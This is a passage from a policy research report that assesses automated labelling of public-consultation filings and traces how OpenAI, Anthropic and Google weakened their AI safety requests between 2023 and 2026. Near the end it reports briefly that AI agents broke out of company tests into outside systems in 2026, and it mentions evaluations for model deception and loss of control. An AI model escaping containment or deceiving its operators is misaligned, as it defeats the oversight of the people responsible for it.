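Carvão and colleagues do not say what counted as a match, which matters a lot because each response has two labels. Two models that each picked two of the six worldviews at random would share at least one label 60% of the time, but both labels only about 7% of the time. Agreement of 85% is therefore impressive if both labels had to match, and much less so if one was enough.

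The 99% agreement on institution type is also partly due to chance, since about 97% of the retained responses belong to Civil Society. If both models used the three groups in the same proportions as the final data, 99% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.81. This is still good, but classifying OpenAI is also the easiest part of the task because the list includes its name.

The study does not include each model's labels for the 16 Big Tech filings. If the models disagreed as often on these as on the other filings, the worldview assigned to two or three of the 16 would depend on which model the researchers had picked. Gemini also labelled filings from its own developer, Google, and from Google's rivals. Nothing in the study suggests that it favoured Google, but comparing its labels with GPT-4 Turbo's for the 16 filings would be an easy check.

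### Labels that overlap

Carvão and colleagues told the models not to rely solely on key phrases and to consider why a submitter used a word, but some of the prompt's definitions still make it hard to separate safety from national security. "Containment" is a cue for both Safety Advocate and National Security Hawk. The word can mean keeping an AI system under control or restraining a rival country, and the prompt doesn't distinguish the two.

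Under another rule, the model should choose National Security Hawk if a response emphasises American leadership in the context of international competition or the national interest. But "compete with China" and "maintain global dominance" are also cues for Accelerationist. The government's request was about American dominance in AI, so a company that repeated the request's language was more likely to receive one of these two labels, whatever it asked for.

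OpenAI's filing is an example of how this can hide a safety request. It opens by warning against "layers of laws and bureaucracy", frames most of its requests in terms of competition with China and asks for relief from state laws, so the prompt's rules point to the labels National Security Hawk and Accelerationist. Those two labels would leave no room to record OpenAI's offer to let the government test its models. Carvão and colleagues never name OpenAI among the hawks in their discussion, which suggests that their reading of one of the most important filings doesn't match the labels their prompt's rules point to. They published the extracted data on Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so anyone can look up the label Gemini gave the filing.

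This scheme is especially likely to miss requests to test models for dangerous abilities, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all justified testing on national security grounds. The finding that safety advocacy was largely absent is probably true of the word "safety" and of explicit talk about catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence about requests for testing.

Intel has the opposite problem. It is classified as a Safety Advocate because of hardware security features that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Carvão and colleagues also cite Intel's hardware security as evidence that it is a Responsible AI Advocate, so closely related requests support two different worldviews.

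Carvão and colleagues conclude that the six worldviews "proved effective for categorizing" the responses. But Gemini had to choose from those six, so the labelling could hardly have shown that they didn't fit. A better test would have let the model propose other labels and counted how often it did.

Carvão's next project, a 2026 tool for scoring AI policies built with a largely different team, dealt with the overlap more openly. The team interviewed 24 experts about the tool, and several pointed out that safety, national security and civil rights often intersect. Some wanted less overlap between the categories, while others thought it was informative. The team kept scoring each policy on every category, an approach that would also work for company filings. They also warned that the output of commercial language models varies with the prompt and the model. An anonymous survey respondent who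 claimed national security expertise wanted them to drop the national security category because of "unacceptable error rates in high-stakes domains".

### Counting citations

Tran and colleagues used their model to identify the evidence commenters cite. This task has clearer answers than choosing a worldview, because a citation usually has a link, footnote or reference that a person can find. They searched the Federal Register for AI-related terms and selected 40 dockets from the 208 results. After they applied the two-page minimum and their other exclusions, 2,664 comments remained. An appendix table for one of their statistical models lists only 26 dockets, and they do not explain the difference.

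They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the citations. To test it, the researchers marked up 101 documents by hand, producing 4,813 examples of citing sentences, links and references. They report three measures. Precision is the share of the model's extractions that were correct, and recall is the share of the real items that the model found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

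| Item extracted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence containing a citation | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Link | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Footnote or reference | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Author's name | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Author's organisation | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

In a filing with 20 citing sentences, the model would on average find 18 and wrongly include about four others. Errors of this size may largely cancel out when researchers compare hundreds of comments, if the model is equally accurate on every type of commenter, which Tran and colleagues did not test. But they are too large for comparing the number of citations in OpenAI's filing with the number in Google's.

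The scores also depend on a generous definition of a match. Tran and colleagues accepted extractions that differed slightly from the human version, which is reasonable when the model adds a heading to an otherwise correct sentence. But the main text gives the minimum similarity as 0.85, while the appendix gives 0.75 for sentences and references and 0.80 for links.

Sorting commenters by type was another source of error. The researchers prompted Claude, Anthropic's language model, to assign each organisation an official industry code. In a test on 100 organisations, it was right 84% of the time. The researchers kept only the codes given with high confidence and classified 54 organisations by hand, so the final error rate is probably lower.

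### What the citations show about business

Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In their model, a business comment of typical length contains about four citations. At the same length, a trade association's comment contains 1.7 times as many, a government body's 2.2 times, a civil society group's 2.3 times and a university's 2.4 times. Individuals cited fewer sources than businesses did.

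The gap is widest for academic research. In the paper's chart, universities cited research articles at 8.16 times the business rate (95% confidence interval 4.56 to 14.60), while the text gives 7.84. Other ratios also differ slightly, such as the one for government bodies citing government sources (3.41 in the chart, 3.33 in the text). These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates and don't change the conclusion.

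Tran and colleagues considered whether companies engage in "information capture", overwhelming regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Their results count against this, at least for citations in public comments. They concluded that businesses act as "issue advocates", who use evidence to promote a favoured policy and rely more on their status and experience than on outside sources.

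That conclusion goes further than citation counts can support, because a company may be the only source for some of what it knows. When Anthropic told the government about its own tests of Claude's biological weapons abilities, there was little outside evidence it could have cited. A low count may therefore mean that a company made unsupported claims, or that it reported first-hand results. The difference matters a great deal to a regulator, but Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used each citation.

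The average also can't be applied to the frontier developers, because the business group contains 709 comments from companies in every industry and the paper has no separate results for AI companies. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI appear only as examples of how the researchers merged names and defined a self-citation. The appendix has no results for any named frontier developer.

More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of the 3,817 self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Tran and colleagues name none of them, so readers cannot tell whether a frontier developer is among the 10 businesses.

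When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations. In Tran and colleagues' table, universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, against 16% for businesses. This contradicts the paper's discussion section, which says that businesses "most often refer to their own research". The count of companies' self-citations may be incomplete, because the researchers could identify who wrote an academic paper more reliably than who owned a website.

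### Tying each label to a quotation

Checking a worldview label requires reading the whole filing. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by attaching every label to the exact words that support it. The paper uses the consultation on the EU's Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law on matters such as manipulative website design and unfair subscriptions. The method would also work on AI consultations.

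Their system has five steps:

1. Software converts PDF attachments to text and removes page numbers, repeated headers and unreadable pages.
2. A script splits the PDFs into paragraphs and scores each one, so that the model can skip fragments with little content.
3. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano processes one paragraph or web-form reply at a time. It can use seven topics that the researchers took from the planned law or create a new one, and must copy at least one supporting quotation for each topic.
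4. A script compares every quotation with the original paragraph.
5. The researchers merge new topics that mean almost the same thing.

The system produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations from 4,322 submissions, and 99.1% of the quotations matched the source exactly or nearly. Beyond the seven original topics, the model created 1,458 new ones, which the researchers reduced to 224, including age verification and digital ownership. Letting a model create topics would also help catch unanticipated requests in company filings, such as Anthropic's suggestion that the Census Bureau ask Americans how they use AI.

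The 99.1% shows that the model rarely invented quotations, but not that the topics were right. Bertaglia and colleagues list a systematic evaluation of topic quality as future work. They ran the model at a temperature setting of 1.0, which lets its answers vary, so a second run could produce different topics. Their website lets users switch between labelled runs to see such differences.

An exact quotation can still mislead a coder, because the model is prompted to quote the smallest passage that clearly supports the topic. For Anthropic's testing request, that passage could be "required to test their systems for these risks", which omits the condition that there must first be evidence of critical risks. The website reduces this problem by displaying the full paragraph beside the quotation.

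The way the system scores paragraphs is another weakness for company filings. Bertaglia and colleagues found that their formula works well on ordinary prose but badly on tables, short statements and lists of policy recommendations, and companies put many of their requests in lists. A fallback keeps up to 60 of the best-scoring paragraphs, which should protect short filings, but some requests in a long one might never reach the model. Web-form replies, which made up 94% of the submissions, skip the scoring, so the totals are weak evidence of how the system handles long corporate documents.

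The Commission did not release the individual responses to its 2024 consultation on general-purpose AI, so nobody outside it could run the system on them. The fairness responses came through the Commission's "Have Your Say" portal, and the researchers have published their processed data.

### Topics without a codebook

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the Action Plan responses using topic modelling, which looks for groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The method needs no labels prepared in advance, so it doesn't force every response into one of six worldviews, but researchers still have to decide what each group of words means.

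The study found that individuals worried mostly about how AI would affect people's lives, while other respondents were more concerned with developing the technology. It also compared the topics in the comments with the published plan and concluded that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policies and development.

Shared topics are weak evidence that companies influenced the plan. A company that opposes export controls and a plan that tightens them would both score highly on export controls. The administration had set out its goal of American dominance in January 2025, before it asked for responses, so companies may have been following the government as much as influencing it. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's related argument that a rule that matches one group's preferences does not by itself prove capture. Karakanta and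 colleagues also treat the private sector as one group, so their comparison can't show whether the plan was closer to OpenAI's filing or to Anthropic's.

### What scale adds for six companies

The large studies are most convincing on differences between groups of respondents. Imbue, an AI company, analyzed the comments on NTIA's 2023 accountability inquiry and found that corporations generally wanted self-regulation, while non-profits and academics wanted enforceable legal standards. Individuals worried mostly about jobs and copyright. Studies by Carvão and colleagues and by Karakanta and colleagues found similar divisions two years later using other methods. Because the pattern appears across different consultations and methods, it probably doesn't depend on the wording of one prompt.

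This background helps to interpret a single company's requests. For example, OpenAI, Google and perhaps Meta asked for preemption, but so did venture capital firms and the main business associations, so it is a poor sign of what makes a frontier developer different. Anthropic's support for compulsory testing stands out much more. However, Carvão and colleagues needed only 45 well-chosen filings, which they read themselves, to find this contrast.

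Automated labels are a poor way to identify the companies' own positions. If a model labels 85% of filings correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all six frontier developers right is 0.85 to the sixth power, or about 38%. Six filings are too few for the errors to cancel out in a total, and a person can read them all in less time than it takes to write and test a good prompt.

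Language models become more useful when researchers follow the six companies through many consultations. If each company had filed in all 40 of Tran and colleagues' dockets, researchers would have 240 filings and perhaps several thousand requests to classify. Two models could each find the requests, copy the words that contain them and suggest labels for topic, stance, strength and frame. Two people would code a random sample from every consultation and check any passage on which the models disagree. They should also check some passages on which the models agree, since both can make the same mistake.

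Checking a model's accuracy on one consultation would not be enough. Imbue concluded from its own analysis that evaluations of a model do not necessarily generalise, and a prompt that works on American filings from 2025 may fail on British or European ones that use other terms for the same policies. Researchers should also remove company names before the model processes the text. Carvão and colleagues let Gemini use file names to identify submitters, but a model given Anthropic's name may base its labels on the company's reputation instead of the requests in its filing.

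## Safety content in company filings from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all responded to a 2023 US inquiry that asked directly about AI oversight and to the 2025 Action Plan consultation. Between the two, OpenAI and Anthropic moved towards requesting less binding rules, while Google's position on licensing barely changed. Journalists who read the Action Plan filings in March 2025 reported that the companies had largely stopped writing about safety, based partly on a few word counts. Those counts are weak evidence, and comparing the companies' requests is a better way to see what changed.

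### Counting "safety" and "freedom"

Platformer published the count that most directly supports the idea of a decline in safety content. It found the word "safety" once each in OpenAI's and Google's filings, never in Meta's, and in Anthropic's only in connection with the AI Safety Institute. Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump's forthcoming AI Action Plan* counted "freedom" instead, and found that OpenAI used it 22 times in 15 pages.

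The table sets Platformer's figures beside a search of the three filings that are public in full.

| Filing | Pages | Platformer's count of "safety" | "Safety" in the filing's text | Where the word appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 1 | 3 | The AI Safety Institute; "safety and security" standards bodies; "safety and security" policies abroad |
| Google | 12 | 1 | 1 | A request for "safety benchmarks" |
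| Anthropic | 10 | Only for the AI Safety Institute | 3 | The US and British institutes, in two places; the title of a cited report |
| Meta | – | 0 | – | – |

Platformer's count of the word "safety" was right for Google's filing and nearly right for Anthropic's, but it missed two uses in OpenAI's. The zero for Meta comes from Platformer alone. The corrected figures make the count look like a worse measure of safety content, since OpenAI and Anthropic tie at three even though Anthropic asked for compulsory testing under some conditions and OpenAI asked for protection from state safety laws.

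OpenAI used "safety" three times, twice in a request that the government represent American companies' interests in safety and security standards bodies and encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth safety and security policies". In neither part of that request did OpenAI ask anyone to measure or prevent severe harm. A search for "safety" misses a better candidate for safety content. In its list of democratic principles, OpenAI wrote that developers should have freedom in exchange for following technical standards that "help keep AI safe for everyone", and that they should be accountable when they don't. Searching for words that begin with "safe" would find that sentence and raise the total to eight, but it would also count a proposal to "safeguard data centers".

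OpenAI wrote "freedom" 16 times and "freedoms" six times, so Tech Brew's figure of 22 is correct if the plural counts. Eighteen of the 22 are in the five-page introduction that Chris Lehane signed, and two of the other four are in section headings. The count therefore mostly reflects how OpenAI introduced its proposals, not their content. For example, "freedom to learn" was OpenAI's name for its position on copyright.

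Anthropic used "security" nearly 50 times, but that total doesn't show how many of those uses would have been "safety" in an earlier year. It includes mentions of the Department of Homeland Security, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Social Security Administration, along with the theft of model weights and the smuggling of chips. Some of these passages are safety content under the broad definition, and some have nothing to do with AI risk.

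Official names also distort counts of the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which is why Anthropic wrote of the "U.S. and U.K. AI Safety and Security Institutes" a few weeks later. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. If Anthropic had sent the same filing in July with updated names, its count of "safety" would have fallen from three to one, although its requests would have been the same.

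### What the companies asked for in 2023

*AI giants reverse course, push Trump to roll back regulations*, an article on the Israeli technology news site CTech, made a broader claim about decline. Drawing on a New York Times report, it contrasted the companies' 2025 requests with the events of May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to Congress and executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

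That comparison mixes two kinds of evidence. The extinction statement was a single sentence that called for reducing the risk to be a global priority and did not mention regulation. Testimony and open letters also reach a different audience from filings. CTech's headline is also wrong that the reversal took "just a year", since the events were nearly two years apart. Comparing filings with filings avoids the first two problems.

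The companies filed with NTIA in June 2023, a few weeks after the statement. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) asked how companies and others could provide assurance that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". It focused mainly on tools for this, such as audits, assessments and certification.

In its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), OpenAI described its own practices. It published a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, with major releases. It also used red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI supported the development of registration and licensing for the most capable future models, and compared this with government licensing of aviation and drug manufacturing. Licence holders might have to assess a model's risks before deploying it and meet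 security standards.

Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) was the more detailed of the two. Anthropic wrote that no robust and comprehensive process existed for evaluating advanced AI systems, and offered a plan for building one. Its public summary, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, lists the main recommendations:

- The government should pay for research on evaluating models, including for critical risks such as deception and autonomy.
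- Companies should have to disclose their evaluation methods and results, confidentially where necessary.
- Developers should report large training runs to the government.
- Outside red-teaming should be compulsory before a model's release.
- If a model passes a defined level of risk and the safeguards are not good enough, its developer should halt deployment and notify regulators.

Anthropic also wanted outside auditors with enough technical skill to understand the models, more research on how models work internally, and clearer antitrust rules so that competitors could cooperate on safety.

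Google told NTIA in 2023 that it preferred a "hub-and-spoke" system to a new government department for AI. Under this system, NIST would advise the existing regulators of each industry. Google's position differed from that of OpenAI, which supported licensing, because a licensing system would need some agency to issue the licences.

### Which requests survived

The next table compares these requests with those in the 2025 filings. A request is "kept" if the company still asked for the same thing with about the same force, "weakened" if it asked for something less binding on the same subject, "dropped" if the later filing has no such request, and "new" if only the later filing has it.

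| Company | Subject | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensing or registration | Supported both for the most capable future models | None | Dropped |
| OpenAI | Testing before release | Risk assessment as a possible condition of a licence | Voluntary government testing, at no particular stage | Weakened |
| OpenAI | State laws | None | Exemption from state rules on frontier model security | New |
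| Anthropic | Outside audits | Auditing framework, skilled outside auditors | Third-party testing for national security risks | Kept, but narrower |
| Anthropic | Testing before release | Compulsory outside red-teaming | Testing required if evidence shows critical risks | Weakened |
| Anthropic | Licensing or registration | Reports of large training runs | None | Dropped |
| Anthropic | Disclosure | Companies must disclose evaluation methods and results | Government should "encourage" companies to share more | Weakened |
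| Anthropic | Reporting danger | Halt deployment and notify regulators above a risk level | Share threat intelligence with government | Weakened |
| Anthropic | Loss of control | Evaluations for deception and autonomy | A study of "control over" highly agentic models | Weakened |
| Google | Licensing or registration | Existing regulators, no AI department | No "regulatory checkpoints" on developing models | Kept (opposed) |

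None of these requests became stronger between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's change on licensing was the largest and clearest. In 2023 the company supported a system in which a developer might need the government's permission to build a model, but in 2025 it wanted a voluntary partnership whose members would receive legal protection.

OpenAI's 2023 position was a weaker commitment than it sounds. It supported "the development of" licensing, which falls short of asking Congress to pass a law, and only for models that nobody had built yet. By March 2025, those models were close to being products. A company can more easily support a rule that applies to nothing it sells, and the filings don't show whether OpenAI would have supported licensing for GPT-4 in 2023.

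Anthropic's requests also weakened between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 it argued that, because there was no good evaluation process, one should be built and parts of it made compulsory. In 2025 it cited much the same gap, but argued that the government needed the capacity to gather evidence before it could decide whether to require testing. The later argument is reasonable, because a law requiring tests is of little use to a government that cannot judge them. But it meant that Anthropic was no longer recommending mandatory outside testing, only preparation for a decision about it.

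The government's role in testing also moved later in a model's life. Anthropic's 2023 proposal put outside red-teaming before release. In 2025 it proposed a federal team to find security vulnerabilities and "assess deployed systems", and a capacity to evaluate models "released onto the open internet". Its general request to test "any powerful AI system" could still include unreleased models, but Anthropic didn't specifically ask for testing before release.

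OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 filings are hard to compare on outside audits. In 2023, OpenAI described outside red-teaming as its own practice and did not propose requiring it of others. In 2025, the only outside checks it mentioned were for cybersecurity. It suggested that companies selling AI to the government could qualify for faster approval with a recognised security accreditation and a recent third-party penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. These checks protect government data but don't examine what a model can do.

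None of the three 2025 filings proposes mandatory reporting of incidents, meaning cases in which an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. Anthropic came closest when it recommended channels through which AI laboratories and the intelligence agencies could share observations of people misusing models. OpenAI instead wanted the government to give companies classified information about threats, so that they could reduce cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

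Google used the word "safety" only once in its 2025 filing, but it still asked for international agreement on "risk thresholds" for frontier models, research into making safeguards hard to remove, and help for a private market in AI evaluation. These measures were all voluntary, and Google firmly objected to mandatory disclosure. It believed that model cards (short descriptions of a model's abilities and limits) and technical reports were enough, and wrote that broader requirements could reveal trade secrets or give adversaries a "roadmap" for getting around a model's protections.

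Another coder might label some items in the table differently. Anthropic's threat intelligence proposal could count as a new request instead of a weaker version of notifying regulators, and its proposed study of control over agentic models may not concern loss of control. Even if both labels changed, none of Anthropic's requests would be stronger than its 2023 version.

### Four explanations for the change

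NTIA asked about audits and certification, and OSTP asked what would sustain American dominance. Companies tend to write about what the government asks them, so a request may be missing from the 2025 filings only because the government didn't raise the subject. This could explain why Anthropic no longer mentioned reporting of large training runs or funding for research on the internal workings of models.

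The consultation's questions are a poor explanation for what companies requested on the subjects they did discuss in 2025. OpenAI wrote a section on how the federal government and AI developers should work together, and proposed a voluntary scheme, although it had once supported a licence. OSTP had let respondents choose their topics, and its suggested list included "technical and safety standards". Anthropic likewise raised testing and disclosure without being asked about either in particular.

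The companies wrote their 2025 filings for a new administration that had mocked concern about safety, and there is good evidence that they chose their words to suit it. It is harder to say whether the administration also caused the weaker requests, because some requests had weakened before it took office.

OpenAI sent its filing on open weights in March 2024 to NTIA, the same agency that received its 2023 comment, and under the same president. NTIA asked about regulation as well as voluntary measures, so OpenAI could have proposed licensing. It instead said that developers of very expensive models should assess catastrophic risks, without asking for a law or a licence. OpenAI had therefore stopped supporting licensing in its filings at least ten months before President Trump returned to office.

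State legislation may also have prompted OpenAI's request for preemption. In 2023 no state had come close to passing a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and OpenAI opposed it, as Tech Brew noted. OpenAI's 2025 filing cites SB 1047 as the kind of rule companies should be exempt from. The request might have been less likely to succeed under a different president, but OpenAI would have had the same reason to make it.

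Anthropic's case fits the new-government explanation better. In October 2024, shortly before the election, it published "The case for targeted regulation", a post that its 2025 filing cites in a footnote. In the post, it argued that companies should have to publish their safety policies. Its position softened in March, when it asked the government only to "encourage" disclosure, and became firmer again in July, when it called for standards. Anthropic may have changed its mind twice, but a simpler explanation is that it moderated the March request for the new government.

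The Frontier Model Forum's filing weakens this explanation. The Forum wrote to the same officials in the same week and gave public safety as a reason for testing, so its members could have used the phrase without breaking any unwritten rule. However, six companies signing a document together each take less risk than one company writing alone.

OSTP's 15-page limit may have affected how much detail the companies gave, but it did not force them to drop safety requests entirely. Anthropic left five pages empty, Google left three, and OpenAI spent five of its 15 on an introduction, so each had room for a sentence on licensing or incident reporting.

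In 2025, all three companies treated testing for dangerous abilities as a matter of national security, so this part of the safety content remained under the label "security".

The change of word from "safety" to "security" can't explain why the request became weaker, though. Anthropic could have repeated its 2023 request for compulsory outside tests on national security grounds. Instead it wrote that developers should have to test their own systems, and only if there was evidence of critical risks. The new vocabulary may also have narrowed the subject. National security is a more obvious reason to test whether a model helps people build biological weapons than to test whether it deceives the people who run it, and the three filings contain no request to test for deception.

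CTech suggests that competition from abroad also played a part, by making cautious oversight look like a handicap to American companies. The timing of the filings can't separate this effect from that of the change of government, because DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration.

Reduced danger from AI models probably does not explain why the companies asked for weaker rules. In its 2025 filing, Anthropic reported a growing risk from biological weapons and expected "dramatic" advances in AI abilities within two to four years.

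The evidence rules out document length and falling risk as explanations for the change in safety content. A shift in vocabulary explains the word counts but not the weaker requests. The evidence can't show how much of the rest is due to new consultation questions, a new president, state bills or Chinese competition. Separating these causes would require the same company's answers to the same question under two administrations, and NTIA has not repeated its 2023 inquiry.

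### Safety language in requests for less oversight

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that technologies companies present as protective can also help those companies escape or reshape regulation. They therefore dispute the link this comparison has drawn so far between more safety content and support for safety rules.

Yew and Judge describe two ways in which companies use protective technology to influence how they are regulated. In the first, avoidance, a company uses encryption, synthetic data or federated learning (training a model on data that stays on users' devices) partly so that it can claim that a privacy or discrimination law doesn't apply to what it does with the data. In the second, change, companies develop safety practices such as model evaluations, alignment techniques (methods of making a model behave as its developer intends) and open releases,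 then use them to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. In both cases the protective purpose makes the technology easier to defend and its effect on regulation harder to notice.

Their second mechanism was proposed for technologies, not consultation filings, but it describes parts of the 2025 filings well. In OpenAI's voluntary scheme, companies would accept government testing in exchange for exemption from state rules on frontier model security. A coder who counted only topics would score OpenAI higher for safety content because of the request about testing. Recording strength as well would show that the measure is voluntary and attached to a request to remove binding ones.

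Google's proposal for "home government" testing could save a lot of duplicated work, but it would also require a British or French regulator to rely on an American test of an American model, in a scheme that Google wanted to keep "narrowly targeted". Similarly, when Google objects to mandatory disclosure, it cites the danger of helping attackers as a reason to publish less.

There are two serious objections to reading the voluntary safety measures in these filings as attempts to prevent legal duties. First, a voluntary measure can do good even if it also serves the company. Anthropic said that voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes had confirmed its findings about biological weapons, and the government learned of a danger that no law would have required Anthropic to report. Second, the argument is hard to test, because almost any safety practice that the law doesn't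 require could be described this way, whether the company is sincere or cynical.

It is easier to tell from the filings whether a company offers a safety measure in place of a rule or as a step towards one. OpenAI's scheme is a replacement, because it includes an exemption from state rules. Anthropic's request for government testing capacity is a step, because it wanted the government to use that capacity to decide whether testing should be compulsory. A sceptic could object that Anthropic never said how much evidence would be enough, so the step might never lead to a rule. Even so, the two requests would have different effects if the government granted them, regardless of how often each company wrote "safety".

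### Requests and filings after March 2025

Three more federal consultations followed in 2025, all about growth. In April the White House asked how to rewrite the national plan for AI research so that the United States would be the "unrivaled world leader in AI", according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. In September it asked which federal rules were holding AI back. In October the government opened a consultation on exports of American AI, with comments due by 28 November.

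The September request matters most here, because it was about regulation. OSTP wanted respondents to identify federal laws, rules, guidance and procedures that "unnecessarily hinder" the development or use of AI, as the Federal Register notice puts it. It sorted barriers into five groups:

1. Rules that assume a human does the work, such as mandatory human supervision, and that an agency could apply more flexibly.
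2. Laws that cannot accommodate some uses of AI at all without being rewritten.
3. Rules that may or may not apply to AI, so that companies hesitate.
4. Rules aimed directly at AI, such as guidance that stops federal employees from using it on their work computers.
5. Organisational problems, such as staff who don't know which exemptions they can grant.

All six questions in the OSTP notice were about barriers or how to remove them, so a company could answer them without mentioning catastrophic risk. But OSTP also acknowledged that "complete de-regulation" would not deliver the benefits of AI and that public trust depended on suitable rules. One question was about how to change unsuitable laws while preserving their purpose, and another was about what standards or guidance would make existing law clearer. A developer could have proposed testing standards in answer to either.

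Word counts would be especially misleading in this docket. Safety rules for cars, medical devices and aircraft are among those most likely to assume a human operator, so a company seeking waivers from them would have to use the word "safety" repeatedly. The companies that use the most safety words could therefore be the ones asking for the most relief from safety rules, which is the simplest case of what Yew and Judge warn about.

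Regulations.gov lists 793 comments, compared with more than 10,000 for the Action Plan. OpenAI's reply, dated 27 October 2025, the day of the deadline, was mainly about electricity. OpenAI welcomed the Action Plan's attention to energy and called electricity "a strategic asset" on which America's lead in AI depended. It compared the 51 gigawatts of generating capacity that the United States added in 2024 with China's 429, and asked for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. Energy had been fourth among the five subjects OpenAI raised in March, but was first in October. The reply did not renew the support for licensing that OpenAI had expressed in 2023.

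One filing can't establish a trend, particularly one that answers a request about barriers. But it fits the direction of OpenAI's earlier filings, in which the government appears first as a possible regulator of frontier models (2023), then as a partner in developing tests (2024), and then as a customer, protector and source of finance (2025).

The administration's attitude changed in 2026 because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the government considered it a national security risk. Officials were discussing an executive order that could create a formal government review of new models before release, according to a New York Times report quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Google, Microsoft and xAI then said they would give CAISI early access to their models. In March 2025, only the Frontier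 Model Forum had asked for testing before release, and xAI was not a member.

Those were announcements, not filings, and they show what the companies would do voluntarily once the government wanted it, but not what rules they would ask for. The more relevant consultation is the one CAISI opened in January 2026 on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own using other software. Its subject overlaps with loss of control and misuse, so safety content would be much more natural there than in a reply about regulatory barriers. Because the consultation was about "security", searching for "safety" would again be the wrong way to find that content.

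No federal consultation on severe risks from AI is known to have opened since the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of company tests and into outside systems. Executives called for regulation that September, but in essays and public remarks. The most recent US filings comparable with those of 2023 are therefore still the ones from 2025, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic renewed its 2023 requests for binding rules.

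## The same companies before US, EU and UK consultations

A company's filings to one government in different years are hard to compare because the questions, the officials and the technology also changed. Filings to different governments within a few weeks of each other avoid part of this problem. If OpenAI writes to the UK and US governments in the same month, changes in its business, leaders or newest models cannot explain why the two filings differ.

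### Matched pairs and their limits

A matched pair is two filings that one company sent to different venues at about the same time. The researcher codes both with the same codebook and compares them subject by subject to see which requests and framings change.

Most differences between a company's filings are probably changes of emphasis, in which the company gives another reason for the same request or leaves out a subject. Two filings contradict each other only if granting one request would defeat the other, or if their factual claims cannot both be true. A third kind of difference arises when a company accepts a legal duty in one country but offers only a voluntary measure in another. These positions are consistent, but they show what the company will accept when a law looks likely.

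Matched pairs of filings can't separate the effect of the audience from the effect of the question. If a company writes about catastrophic risk to one government but not another, it may have judged that the second wouldn't want to hear about it, or it may have answered only the questions each government asked.

Each government also works under different law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes the UK as less cautious than the EU but more willing to address risks than the US. Britain has relied on existing regulators to oversee how people use AI, whereas the EU also regulates the development of the most capable models. On copyright, American courts decide whether training on protected work counts as fair use. Since 2014, British law has had an exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections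 of material), but only for non-commercial purposes (DLA Piper, 2026). A company that wants to train commercial models on protected work in both countries therefore has to ask the White House for support in the courts and the British government for a new law.

Adding another company helps separate the company's influence from the venue's. If OpenAI and Google both drop a subject in their UK filings, the British consultation is probably the cause, but if only Google drops it, the reason is more likely specific to Google.

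### OpenAI on copyright in London and Washington

OpenAI responded to the British copyright consultation on 25 February 2025, its closing day, and to the US consultation on the AI Action Plan 16 days later. In April it published its response to the British consultation in *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025).

The British government had set out four options: leave copyright law unchanged, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception from which rights holders could opt out. It preferred the opt-out. OpenAI asked for the broad exception, arguing that if opting out were easy, most copyrighted data might become unavailable.

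| Subject | UK filing, 25 February | US filing, 13 March | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main copyright request | A new exception in law | Defence of fair use at home and abroad | Same aim under different law |
| Main frame | Investment and talent will go elsewhere | China will win the race | Emphasis |
| Duties on developers who train on copyrighted work | Three legal conditions | None proposed | Strength |
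| State of American copyright law | It protects AI development | It needs the government's help | Close to a contradiction |
| Other countries' copyright rules | Each country may write its own | Washington should resist foreign rules | Depends on what "resist" covers |
| Severe harm from AI | Not discussed | Voluntary government testing | Probably the question asked |

OpenAI's British filing does not mention China, the main rival in its American one. OpenAI instead compared the UK with the EU, the US, Japan and Singapore, and said Britain could become "the AI capital of Europe". It warned that developers might "deprioritize the market" if the UK required more disclosure than other countries, and might leave if copyright exceptions did not cover the everyday running of models. Such warnings are more credible in a medium-sized market. Ritchie and colleagues note that the UK lacks both the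 EU's power to shape markets and the US's direct influence over the industry.

OpenAI made some of its US arguments in milder form to British officials, telling them that democratic governments should lead AI development and that detailed disclosure of training data could affect national security.

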